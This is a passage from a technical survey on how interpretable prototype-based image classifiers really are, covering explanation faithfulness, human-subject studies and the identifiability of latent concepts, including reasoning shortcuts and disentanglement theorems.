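| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 4.5 → 4.1 |

ProtoPNet's accuracy on unaltered photographs hardly changed, at 76.5%. The penalty makes training about 40% slower, and the random rectangles alone give much of the benefit. With only the rectangles, ProtoPNet's activation change fell to 5.0% and its rank change to 1.8, while its accuracy rose to 78.6%. The box still moved, however, with a location change of 16.7%. For ProtoPool, whose prototypes serve several species, neither the penalty nor the rectangles helped much.

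TesNet did well even without the remedy. Sacha and colleagues think the likely cause is its similarity function, which projects a patch onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between the two. The right angles between its prototypes seem less likely to be the cause, because TesNet remained about as robust when they retrained it without the penalties that keep its prototypes apart. The choice of encoder also matters. With VGG16, whose cells depend on smaller regions of the image, ProtoPNet's activation change was only 7.0% before any remedy.

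Other researchers have tried to draw a better picture without retraining the network. Davoodi and colleagues point out that a rectangle can mislead even if the similarity map is right. If the map has two hot spots in the background on either side of a bird, the smallest rectangle around both contains the bird. They outline the hot spots instead. Another method, prototypical relevance propagation, traces a prototype's score back through the layers to individual pixels. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that it gave a more precise picture for the western grebe, where it highlighted the edges of the upper body. But for a red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck, it highlighted the beak when the prototype's own picture showed the back of the head. It tended to highlight nearby edges, which did little to help viewers understand what the prototype stood for.

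The same doubt applies to newer networks that have no separate projection step. Carretero and colleagues describe the patch where an OPAL prototype peaks as the exact evidence for that prototype's contribution. The cell at that patch does supply the number, but OPAL's encoder, too, computes each cell from an area wider than the patch. A more reliable solution is to limit the area each cell can depend on, as Saralajew and colleagues did with their patches of 33 by 33 pixels.

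### One patch, several properties

Suppose a prototype's picture shows a grebe's neck, and only pixels on the neck affect the prototype's score. The prototype could still respond to the neck's length, its white front, the sharp border between white and black, or the smoothness of the feathers.

In *This Looks Like That, Because...*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues alter one visual property of an image at a time, such as its colour or texture, and measure how much each prototype's similarity to the image changes. This nearly isolates the effect of each property. But Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) object in *This Looks Like Those* that the result is too coarse, because a viewer who learns that texture matters to a prototype still doesn't know which texture.

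LucidPPN, a network that Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues published in 2025, builds the separation into the classifier. One branch receives the photograph in greyscale, so it can use shape and texture but not colour, and another branch uses only colour. A user can then see how much of the evidence came from each branch, though the greyscale branch still mixes shape and texture. In the comparison by Carretero and colleagues, LucidPPN scored 81.5% on CUB, against 84.2% for an ordinary network. On a dataset of 196 car models, it scored 91.6% against 87.8%. Colour helps to identify a bird but not the model of a car, which may be why separating it lowers accuracy only on the birds.

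Ma and colleagues took another approach and gave each prototype several pictures. If five patches show different birds in different poses and all of them are the same shade of blue, the viewer can guess that the prototype responds to the blue. In their method, ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in the embedding space instead of a single point. For a patch $z$, a ball with centre $c_j$ and size $r_j$ gives the similarity

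$$s_j(z) = \min\left(\log\frac{\|z - c_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - c_j\|^2 + \varepsilon},\; \log\frac{r_j + 1}{r_j + \varepsilon}\right).$$

The score rises as the patch approaches the centre, until the squared distance falls to $r_j$. All patches inside the ball therefore get the same score, so any training patch among them is an equally valid picture of the prototype, and projection is unnecessary.

The balls must contain training patches, so Ma and colleagues changed ProtoPNet's cluster cost to draw several prototypes towards each image instead of one. Another penalty, on $r_j^2$, keeps the balls small. How many balls contain patches also depends on their starting size. In a version based on ProtoPool, a starting value of 4.0 left only 61 of the 202 prototypes with any training patch inside, and removing the empty ones lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. At 5.0, every prototype had at least one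 patch and accuracy was 85.0%. Ma and colleagues warn that a ball that is too large will contain unrelated patches, but the training does not check whether the patches in a ball share a nameable property.

One of their examples shows how the extra pictures can change an interpretation. The male ruby-throated hummingbird has a bright red throat, and a ProtoPNet prototype for the species shows that throat. In the ProtoConcepts version, the pictures for a similar prototype include both red and grey throats. Ma and colleagues conclude that it represents something broader, a grey head and the transition to a white breast. The two prototypes come from separately trained networks, so this does not prove that ProtoPNet's own prototype represented more than a red throat. But a viewer with only one picture would have had no reason to consider that it might.

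Some prototypes don't correspond to a single property. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues generated images of simple solids, with three classes that each combined three shapes, and expected ProtoPNet to learn one prototype per shape. Instead, some prototypes covered part of a cube together with part of a cone, and all the prototypes of one class showed background. The network still had high test accuracy.

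### Scores based on annotated body parts

CUB's annotations of body parts let researchers check automatically whether a prototype keeps matching the same part. *Consistency* measures how reliably a prototype matches one annotated part across test images of its class. *Stability* measures whether it still matches that part after random noise is added to the image. *Purity*, used in the PIPNet paper, is the share of a prototype's best-matching patches that show the same part.

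One prototype from Sinhamahapatra and colleagues is inconsistent. Its picture shows the neck of a rusty blackbird, but in the test photographs it matched most closely, it responded most strongly sometimes to the eyes, sometimes to the beak and sometimes to the neck.

Most of the experiments described so far used ProtoPNet, which dates from 2018. Carretero and colleagues compared it with later networks in 2026, reusing published scores where they existed and computing the others by the same procedure:

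| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIPNet | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |

The three most recent networks have much higher consistency than the older ones, and two of them are also much more stable. Each seems to do well because of a different part of its design. LucidPPN uses the output of a separate network that discovers object parts, and Carretero and colleagues suggest that this helps explain its high consistency. PIPNet is trained on altered copies of each image, which resembles the stability test. Much of OPAL's advantage comes from making the prototypes compete for each location and then taking only the highest response. Without these two steps, its consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and its stability from 75.9 to 65.1,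 while its accuracy changed only from 85.6% to 85.0%.

These scores, including ProtoPNet's 28.3, can vary a lot with the encoder. ProtoPNet did far worse on a similar measure when Zhu and colleagues gave it DINOv2 features. A fair comparison would therefore train every network on the same encoder.

A high consistency score also doesn't show which feature of a part the prototype responds to. A prototype that always lands on the neck is perfectly consistent whether it responds to the neck's length, colour or outline. The same doubt applies to this score as to the box, because the score depends on where the similarity map peaks. A prototype could peak on the neck every time and still get much of its similarity score from the surrounding water.

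### What people make of the pictures

Automatic scores involve no viewer, but Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran the first studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with people, as part of a larger project with 950 participants. They recruited 50 people for each study through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used birds because few participants would know the species, and hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

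In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They also rated how similar each prototype was to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, their ratings barely correlated with the network's own similarity scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between the two.

Participants who saw ProtoTree's explanations judged its predictions correctly 53.6% of the time, which was too close to the 50% expected from guessing to rule out chance. The same people correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree, so the tree format itself was not the obstacle. With ProtoPNet, participants accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also more than half of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, in which people who see an explanation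 tend to believe the prediction.

They therefore designed a second task, in which participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Participants reached 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, so the pictures did convey some information. But they did better with Grad-CAM, which colours the regions of the image that influenced the prediction, reaching 71.2%.

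Ma and colleagues used a similar task to test whether several pictures per prototype help. Participants saw explanations for the network's two highest-scoring species and had to say which one it had predicted. They were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, where guessing would give 50%. The difference is statistically significant, but the study used only ten photographs, so a different set could give a different result. Participants also didn't have to say what any prototype meant. Müller found that people may mistake sensible variety for error, so additional pictures might not always help.

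Davoodi and colleagues criticise the design of HIVE. They argue that fine-grained similarity ratings are unreliable because people use the steps of a rating scale differently, and that two prototype networks and one dataset are too few. They also object that the study grouped the prototypes by species and hid their scores, although these networks combine scores from prototypes of all species. They consider ProtoPNet's rectangles misleading, for the reason given earlier. These criticisms are fair, especially the one about the rectangles, since some participants may have rated regions that had little to do with the match.

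In their own design, people make choices instead of giving ratings, and they answer separate questions about three things: whether a prototype's picture makes sense by itself, whether it resembles the region it matches, and whether they can work out the prediction from the explanation. The researchers tested six prototype networks on birds, cars and a small set of animals, and admitted only workers who had passed a qualification test.

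Participants found 95.2% of TesNet's prototypes acceptable, 89.6% of ProtoTree's and 65.5% of ProtoPNet's. They judged a prototype and its matched region to be similar much less often, in 43.0% of cases for TesNet, 40.4% for ProtoPNet and 35.0% for ProtoTree. So although Davoodi and colleagues reject HIVE's method, they confirm its main finding. They also show that a prototype can look sensible by itself and still match regions that people don't find similar to it.

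In the last test, people saw a photograph's ten strongest prototypes, with their relative scores and a number for each prototype's class, and guessed which class the network had chosen. They were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet but only 48.8% for ProtoPool, where each prototype came with three class numbers. However, a participant could get the right answer without looking at the pictures, by checking which class number came up most often with high scores. So the test shows only that people can follow the last step of the calculation, which was already easy to understand.

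People may be able to identify a class from a set of pictures but find few of the individual pictures useful. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues showed 15 people prototypes for ten everyday categories, such as snowmobiles. They guessed the category correctly 98% of the time from ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% of the time from ProtoTree's. Yet they rated only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's as fully useful for identifying the category. All of these studies predate LucidPPN and OPAL, so we don't yet know whether higher consistency makes the pictures easier for people to interpret.

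### When the strongest prototypes do not settle the class

ProtoPNet explanations usually show only the ten prototypes with the highest scores. Even if a viewer understood all ten perfectly, the prototypes not shown might have determined the outcome.

Davoodi and colleagues tested this by deleting all but the strongest prototypes and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. With ten prototypes, ProtoPNet kept most of its predictions, but ProtoPool kept only 12%, rising to 39% with 100 of its 202 prototypes. The researchers showed participants only photographs that had passed this check, so the results on guessing the class apply to the cases where a short explanation works best.

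Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, set a stricter standard. They consider an explanation sufficient only if every image that fits it gets the same prediction. Their example is an imaginary network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins with five prototypes. If the prototypes' scores are $a_1, \dots, a_5$, the class scores are

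$$\text{emperor} = 10a_1 + 10a_2 + 7a_3, \qquad \text{royal} = 5a_3 + 10a_4 + 15a_5.$$

The fourth prototype stands for the beak of a royal penguin. An image with the prototype scores $(1, 3, 1, 8, 2)$ gets class scores of 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, and the explanation is that the network found a royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8. An image with the prototype scores $(6, 7, 1, 8, 2)$ has the same strongest prototype, with the same score, so it gets the same explanation. But its class scores are 137 for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network predicts an emperor penguin.

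This standard is stricter than the deletion test because it allows the missing prototypes to take any value up to the lowest score shown, whereas deletion sets them all to zero. Whether ten prototypes are enough depends on which species they belong to. In a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per species and its initial weights of 1 and −0.5, no rival can overtake the grebe if the ten strongest prototypes all belong to the grebe, because each of a rival's ten prototypes can at most equal the weakest of them. If the ten come from several species, this argument fails, and prototypes that the user never sees may determine the prediction.

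To obtain explanations that do guarantee the prediction, Soria and colleagues list pairs of a prototype and a patch, together with the distance between them. They call such a list an abductive latent explanation if the stated distances are enough to prove the predicted class. The proof can use the geometry of the embedding space. For a patch $z$ and two prototypes $p_i$ and $p_j$, the triangle inequality gives

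$$|d(z, p_j) - d(p_j, p_i)| \;\le\; d(z, p_i) \;\le\; d(z, p_j) + d(p_j, p_i).$$

Suppose a patch is 0.1 away from a head prototype, and the head prototype is 2 away from a wing prototype. The patch must then be at least 1.9 away from the wing prototype, which limits that prototype's similarity on this patch to about 0.24. One stated distance can constrain the scores of many prototypes that the explanation does not mention. The proof is complete if these limits leave only one class that could have the highest score.

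A list of all pairs of a prototype and a patch is always sufficient, but for a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and 49 patches it would have 98,000 entries. Soria and colleagues therefore look for lists from which no pair can be dropped without losing the guarantee. The guarantee covers the prototypes' scores, not their meanings. In the penguin example, names such as "royal beak" are only there to help the reader and don't come from the training or the proof.

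## Why class labels leave the meaning of latent concepts open

Training on class labels teaches a classifier to predict the right classes, and many different embeddings support this equally well. Some differ only in the direction of their axes, while others contain units that respond to entirely different things. Class labels provide no basis for choosing between these embeddings, so naming the units requires another source of information.

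### Turning the axes

Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions. The first measures the length of a bird's neck and the second the redness of its eye. One bird has the embedding $z = (2, 1)$ and a prototype lies at $p = (1, 3)$, so the squared distance between them is $1^2 + 2^2 = 5$. Now rotate the whole space by multiplying both vectors by

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

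The bird moves to $(0.4, 2.2)$ and the prototype to $(-1.8, 2.6)$. The squared distance is still $2.2^2 + 0.4^2 = 5$. Each new coordinate mixes neck and eye, but every prediction stays the same.

This works in any number of dimensions. A rotation satisfies $R^\top R = I$, so

$$\|Rz - Rp\|^2 = (z-p)^\top R^\top R\,(z-p) = \|z-p\|^2.$$

If the encoder ends in a linear layer, that layer's weights can absorb $R$ without changing the classification error. If the classifier uses weighted sums instead of distances, the embedding can also be stretched and skewed as long as the classifier's weights change to match, because $w \cdot z = (A^{-\top}w) \cdot (Az)$ for any invertible matrix $A$.

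The argument does not apply to networks that treat each latent coordinate separately. In PIPNet and OPAL, each latent dimension is itself a prototype and competes with the others, so rotating the latent space would change the predictions. The predictions therefore depend on the choice of axes, but this does not establish what any axis means.

Prototypes are less arbitrary than coordinates. A rotation preserves all distances, so each prototype keeps the same nearest patches in the same order, and so the same pictures. But it is still unclear which shared property brings those patches together. It could be a grebe's white throat or the black cap above it, for example, and these two explanations differ only on birds that have one feature without the other. Even then, the class label may not reveal the difference, because the classifier can use its other prototypes to get the class right.

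### The impossibility theorem for unlabelled images

Perhaps the images themselves could single out the right axes, without any labels. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that they cannot do so in general. A representation is *disentangled* if each factor that varies between images, such as neck length or lighting, has its own latent dimension. In the theorem, the factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$ are statistically independent, with density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, and together they generate the image. If there are at least two factors, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while

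$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere.}$$

So a small change in any one factor changes every coordinate of $f(z)$.

Such a function is easy to construct from a rotation. If all factors follow the same bell-shaped normal distribution, a cloud of points drawn from them looks the same from every angle, and the rotation alone is enough. For other distributions, first stretch each factor separately until it is normal, then rotate, then undo the stretching:

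$$f = T^{-1} \circ R \circ T, \qquad T_i(z_i) = \Phi^{-1}(F_i(z_i)).$$

Here $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution function of factor $i$, $\Phi$ is that of the standard normal distribution, and $R$ is a rotation matrix without zeros. For example, if two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the rotation is 45 degrees, the point $(0.5, 0.5)$ stays where it is, but $(0.5, 0.9)$ moves to about $(0.18, 0.82)$. The original points differ only in the second factor, but the new points differ in both coordinates.

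No one can tell from the images alone whether $z$ or $f(z)$ generated them, because both produce the same images with the same probabilities. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) adds that even infinitely many images would not help.

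Locatello and colleagues acknowledge limits to their theorem. It covers arbitrary ways of generating images, whereas real images may have a structure that favours one solution, and a learning method may happen to favour the same one. Such tendencies are called *inductive biases*, and the theorem shows that they are necessary in both the method and the data. The theorem also assumes independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption.

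Locatello and colleagues also checked whether the biases of existing methods were enough in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, which mostly showed simple or computer-generated objects whose true factors they knew. All the methods were variational autoencoders, which encode each image as a small cloud of points instead of a single point and learn to reconstruct the image from it. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how disentangled the results were. The rest came from the training settings and the random starting point. Settings that had worked well on another dataset beat randomly chosen ones only 59.3% of the time. They found no way to recognise the good models without knowing the true factors.

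### Two concepts and one class label

The impossibility theorem does not apply directly to a bird classifier, because the classifier has labels. But a small example shows that class labels leave a similar gap. Suppose a bird belongs to the class if exactly one of two concepts, "red eye" and "long neck", is present. A network predicts the two concepts, and a fixed rule computes the class from its predictions. The code 10 stands for a bird with only a red eye, 01 for a bird with only a long neck, 11 for a bird with both, and 00 for a bird with neither.

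A *concept map* gives the network's predicted pair for each of the four true pairs, so there are $4^4 = 256$ maps. The network gets the class right if it predicts 00 or 11 for a bird that is truly 00 or 11, and 01 or 10 for a bird that is truly 01 or 10. With two choices for each true pair, $2^4 = 16$ maps predict every class correctly, but only one of them also gets the concepts right. The table shows four of the 16.

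| True pair | Correct map | Concepts swapped | Both reversed | One unit copies the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 11 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 10 | 10 | 01 |
| 10 | 10 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 00 | 00 |

In the last column, the "red eye" unit never responds and the "long neck" unit matches the class label. If the four kinds of bird are equally common, each unit agrees with its concept half the time, which is no better than chance. The "red eye" unit can follow any rule, as long as the "long neck" unit compensates. There are 16 possible rules, one for each yes-or-no function of two yes-or-no inputs, and each rule gives one of the 16 maps.

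Concept labels remove this freedom. If someone labels the concepts of birds of type 00, the network has to predict 00 for them instead of 11. This leaves eight maps, however many birds of that type are labelled. Labels for a second combination leave four maps, for a third two, and for the fourth only the correct one.

The count assumes that the network treats all birds with the same true pair alike. If a real network does not, there are more solutions, and a label for one bird may not carry over to another.

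The count also depends on the network's design. If the "red eye" unit can depend only on the eye and the "long neck" unit only on the neck, only two maps remain, the correct one and the one that reverses both concepts. One labelled combination is then enough to tell them apart. If the network also has to learn the class rule, as an ordinary classifier does, the number of possible maps rises to 84, because a map works as long as it never gives two combinations from different classes the same predicted concepts.

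More classes help only if the rule is known. If every combination had its own class, only the correct map would fit the labels under a fixed rule, but 24 maps would fit if the rule were learned. A classifier trained only on labels to identify 200 bird species also has to learn its rule, and it has far more concepts.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Some real systems do have a fixed rule. In *neurosymbolic* systems, a neural network predicts concepts, and logical rules written by people determine the label from those concepts. Developers often train these systems on class labels alone because concept labels are expensive. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible but predicts concepts that differ from the true ones. The 15 wrong maps in the example are all reasoning shortcuts.

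*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. This rule allows more wrong maps than "exactly one". Three of the four combinations of pedestrian and red light require the car to stop, so $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ maps always produce the correct action. In one of them, the car registers pedestrians as red lights. This mistake stays hidden until someone reuses the learned concepts with a new rule. For example, if the new rule lets the car pass a red light in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the road, the car would drive on towards a pedestrian.

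The training examples matter as much as the rule. Another of their examples is a network that learns to read handwritten digits only from the sums of pairs. Suppose it is trained on a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. There are ten ways to read the first pair and six ways to read the second, so 60 readings fit the labels. Adding a pair of 4s with the label 8 fixes the readings of 4 and 5 and leaves six possible readings. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe a version with even less supervision, in which the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to a third, which the network also has to read. It can satisfy this rule by reading every image as 0.

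Trained networks do learn these shortcuts. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) tested the neurosymbolic system DeepProbLog on a three-concept task related to the "exactly one" task, in which the label is positive if an odd number of concepts is present. By the same count as before, $4^8 = 65{,}536$ concept maps predict every label correctly, and the trained system learned one that gets the concepts wrong.

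Formally, a shortcut is a relabelling $\alpha$ of the concepts that leaves the output of the rule $\beta$ unchanged, so that $\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$ for every combination $c$. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) gives a formula for counting the solutions, under simplifying assumptions that include a single correct label for each combination. Counting is hard for larger rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules and proves that deciding whether a task is free of them is coNP-complete. No known method is therefore fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

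When several combinations of concepts fit the labels, a network's predictions should ideally be uncertain. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the target as equal probabilities for all of those combinations. But many networks predict each concept independently, so they cannot represent "either 01 or 10". If such a network gives each concept a probability of one half, it also gives 00 and 11 a probability of a quarter each, although the label rules them out. So it ends up favouring one combination without evidence for it, and users can't tell this from its confidence.

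Marconato, Morettin and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are hard to detect or prevent without concept labels. A few labels can sometimes be enough. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit to choose between concept meanings that fit the class labels equally well.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Researchers who want to avoid concept labels have to replace them with assumptions. A solution is *identifiable* if the data and assumptions allow no other solution, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the units.

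Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, provide a general way to work out what a set of assumptions achieves. They treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the embedding. Some of the assumptions concern how the concepts are distributed, and others concern how the embedding depends on them. Each of these two groups allows certain transformations of the concepts, $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{Q})$ for the distribution and $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{K})$ for the dependence. Under some technical conditions, only transformations that both groups allow can remain undetected:

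$$\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{Q}) \cap \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{K}) \subseteq G.$$

If $G$ contains only harmless changes, the concepts are identifiable.

In this framework, three assumptions together remove the rotation problem. If the embedding is a linear mixture of the concepts, every invertible matrix is a possible transformation. If the concepts are also statistically independent and have equal variance, only rotations and reflections remain. If, in addition, at most one concept is normally distributed, the cloud of points no longer looks the same from every angle, and only reorderings and changes of sign remain. The last two assumptions are the basis of *independent component analysis* (ICA), a classical statistical method.

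Squires and Ravikumar also apply the framework to *sparse autoencoders*, which express an embedding as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If each embedding uses at most $s$ entries, and any $2s$ entries of the dictionary are linearly independent, the dictionary is identifiable up to order and scale. Ordinary sparse autoencoders do not enforce this linear independence. Squires and Ravikumar cite earlier findings that training the same autoencoder twice on the same data, from different random starting points, can produce very different concepts.

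#### Separate effects on the image

Bird concepts are rarely independent. Species with a white belly may tend to have a white throat too, and ICA cannot separate concepts that vary together. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) therefore look at how the concepts affect the pixels. They assume that a trained encoder represents each concept as a direction in the embedding space, so that $e = Dz$ for some invertible matrix $D$. They want a matrix $M$ that undoes the mixing, with $Me = PSz$, where $P$ reorders the concepts and $S$ rescales them. The table lists four methods that provably find such a matrix, starting with principal component analysis (PCA), another classical method.

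| Method | What it assumes about the concepts | What else it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Their directions in the embedding are at right angles |
| ICA | Independent, at most one normally distributed | Nothing further |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Nothing | Each concept changes different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | Nothing | The concepts change the image in directions at right angles, and the relative sizes of these changes vary between images |

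The last two methods also require an encoder that ignores any change to the image that no concept explains. The condition on relative sizes is necessary. Without it, if one concept controls the left half of the sky and another the right half, and both always act in the same way, the method could equally well find an "upper sky" and a "lower sky".

Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on computer-generated scenes with six known factors. They used embeddings from four kinds of variational autoencoder, each with three different pairs of factors correlated. The disjoint-mechanisms method recovered the factors best in 11 of the 12 combinations. Its scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.75, where 1 means that each discovered concept matches exactly one factor. On a classifier's embedding, ICA scored much higher than the disjoint-mechanisms method when the factors were uncorrelated (0.65 against 0.37),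 but slightly lower under the strongest correlation (0.41 against 0.44). So the best method depends on facts about the concepts that a user may not know.

Leemann and colleagues also searched for 30 concepts in the embedding of a classifier trained on CUB. The first concept runs from mostly black birds to white birds and correlates with the attribute "primary color: white". They acknowledge that real images rarely satisfy the assumptions strictly. Disjoint pixels are plausible for a bird's wing and beak, but not for the colour and pattern of the same wing.

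#### Diversity across classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, prove that class labels are enough to separate the concepts under certain conditions. The main condition, *structural diversity*, requires that for any two concepts, each appears in some class without the other. If every species with a red eye also had a long neck, the condition would fail. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that all share the features "barks" and "furry". Comparing those breeds can't separate the two features.

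If the condition holds, each learned unit is an invertible function of one true concept, $\hat{z}_i = h_i(z_{\pi(i)})$, where $\pi$ is an unknown reordering of the concepts. Properties that do not depend on the class, such as lighting, can be separated from the rest only as a group. If the condition fails for some concepts, what is unique to one class can still be separated from the concepts of another under a weaker result.

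This is consistent with the example with 16 maps, because Zheng and colleagues assume a model that reproduces the full distribution of images in each class, a much stronger requirement than predicting an image's class. Their concepts are also continuous quantities that vary independently within a class. They argue that "wings" and "feathers" are related in general but become independent once we know that the animal is a bird. This independence is harder to accept for species whose males and females differ in several features, because those features vary together within the species.

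On artificial data, the method recovered the concepts more accurately and consistently when the data met the conditions. On photographs of clothing, it found units that change the sleeve length of a pullover or the heel height of a boot. The researchers supplied these names after viewing images in which one unit varied at a time.

#### Effects at right angles, in every combination

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use neither class labels nor independent concepts. They make two main assumptions about how the concepts $z$ generate an image $x = f(z)$. The first is that small changes in different concepts change the image in directions at right angles:

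$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

The second condition is that every combination of concept values can occur, even if some are rare. With some further technical conditions, the concepts are then identifiable up to their order and a possibly nonlinear rescaling of each one.

Their example of a ball on a field shows why the second assumption is needed. We can describe the ball's position by its distances along two sides of the field, or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. In both descriptions, changing each quantity separately moves the ball in perpendicular directions. But on a rectangular field, only the distances along the sides can take every combination of values, because the farthest the ball can be from the fixed point depends on the direction. On a suitable fan-shaped field, the same reasoning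 would favour distance and direction. So the concepts this method recovers depend on which combinations of values occur in the world.

Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without suitable biases. Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that it is impossible, but the two theorems are compatible, because the new one shows that effects at right angles would be a sufficient bias.

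They trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine concepts. Models without the right-angle constraint fitted the data just as well but failed to recover the concepts. Models with the constraint often recovered them nearly perfectly, even when the concepts were statistically dependent. This confirms the theory, but only on data built to satisfy it. Another experiment suggests why variational autoencoders sometimes separate factors without labels. Their standard design favours effects at right angles, and when Simon and colleagues removed that feature, the average disentanglement score on computer-generated scenes fell from 0.53 to 0.18.

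The assumption that every combination of concepts is possible is doubtful for birds. A wing cannot be both plain and striped, and a collection of photographs contains only the combinations that existing species have.

### Identified units still have no names

Even if all these assumptions held, none of the results would name the units. The units could still come in any order and on any scale, so unit 7 might measure neck length, or eye redness with the sign reversed. Leemann and colleagues could call one of their concepts "white" only because people had annotated the colours of the birds in CUB.

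Identification does reduce the number of labels needed. In the example with two concepts, suppose we know that each unit follows exactly one concept. Only four of the 16 maps fit: the correct one, and those with the concepts swapped, both reversed, or both swapped and reversed. To find the correct map, we then need labels for only two combinations, such as 00 and 01, instead of all four.

The saving can be much larger with more concepts. Suppose a network had one perfectly identified yes-or-no unit for each of CUB's 112 concepts, but in an unknown order and with unknown signs. A unit's responses to $m$ labelled photographs form a pattern of $m$ yes-or-no values. Telling apart 112 concepts and their 112 opposites requires at least 224 different patterns. Eight photographs allow $2^8 = 256$, so they could be enough if their labels were complete and correct and photographs with the right combinations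 of concepts existed. In practice, the units are not perfectly identified and the labels contain errors, so the number needed would be much higher.

### Alignment with human concepts

Marconato and colleagues define alignment in a way that separates these steps. Each readable unit $M_j$ depends on one nameable property of the scene, $G_{\pi(j)}$, and on noise $N_j$, so that $M_j = \mu_j(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j)$. The unit must not change while that property stays fixed, and its average value must either always rise or always fall as the property increases. Every nameable property must have at least one unit, and may have several.

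The first condition, that the unit ignores all other properties, is equivalent to disentanglement. To measure how far a unit falls short of it, compare the unit's behaviour when only property $i$ is fixed with its behaviour when the other properties are also set to particular values:

$$\mathrm{EMPIDA}(G_i, M_j) = \mathbb{E}_{g_i}\Big[\max_{g_{-i}} d\big(p(M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i)),\; p(M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i, G_{-i} \leftarrow g_{-i}))\big)\Big].$$

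Here $d$ measures the difference between two probability distributions, and $do$ means that someone sets the property instead of observing it. The score takes the worst case over the other properties and averages it over the values of property $i$. The first condition holds if every readable unit has a nameable property for which the score is zero.

Setting the properties is necessary because observation alone cannot distinguish two concepts that always occur together. A unit that meets the first condition also cannot leak information about other concepts.

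The second condition goes beyond disentanglement because it rules out units that depend on a single property but scramble the order of its values. The identifiability results mostly avoid this problem, because rescaling a concept either preserves or reverses its order, as does any continuous, invertible function of a single quantity. If the assumptions behind these results hold, the recovered units are therefore aligned with the properties that generated the images.

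But a network can be aligned without anyone knowing $\pi$, because the definition only requires that a suitable $\pi$ exists. All four remaining maps in the two-concept example are aligned by this definition, including the one in which the unit called "red eye" responds to long necks. Marconato and colleagues describe a way to find $\pi$, called *name transfer*. Someone collects or creates inputs with known concepts, feeds them to the network, and looks for the unit that changes along with each concept.

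The properties that generate an image may also differ from the concepts people use. A colour-blind person may be unable to distinguish two wavelengths of light that both affect the picture. Most people see only that an apple is red and have no concept of the biological processes that make it look ripe. A network could recover the exact concentration of each pigment in a bird's feathers and still have no unit that a birdwatcher would call "rufous". Marconato and colleagues therefore apply the same definition again, replacing the generating properties $G$ with a particular person's concepts $H$.

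## Finding labelled concepts inside a trained network

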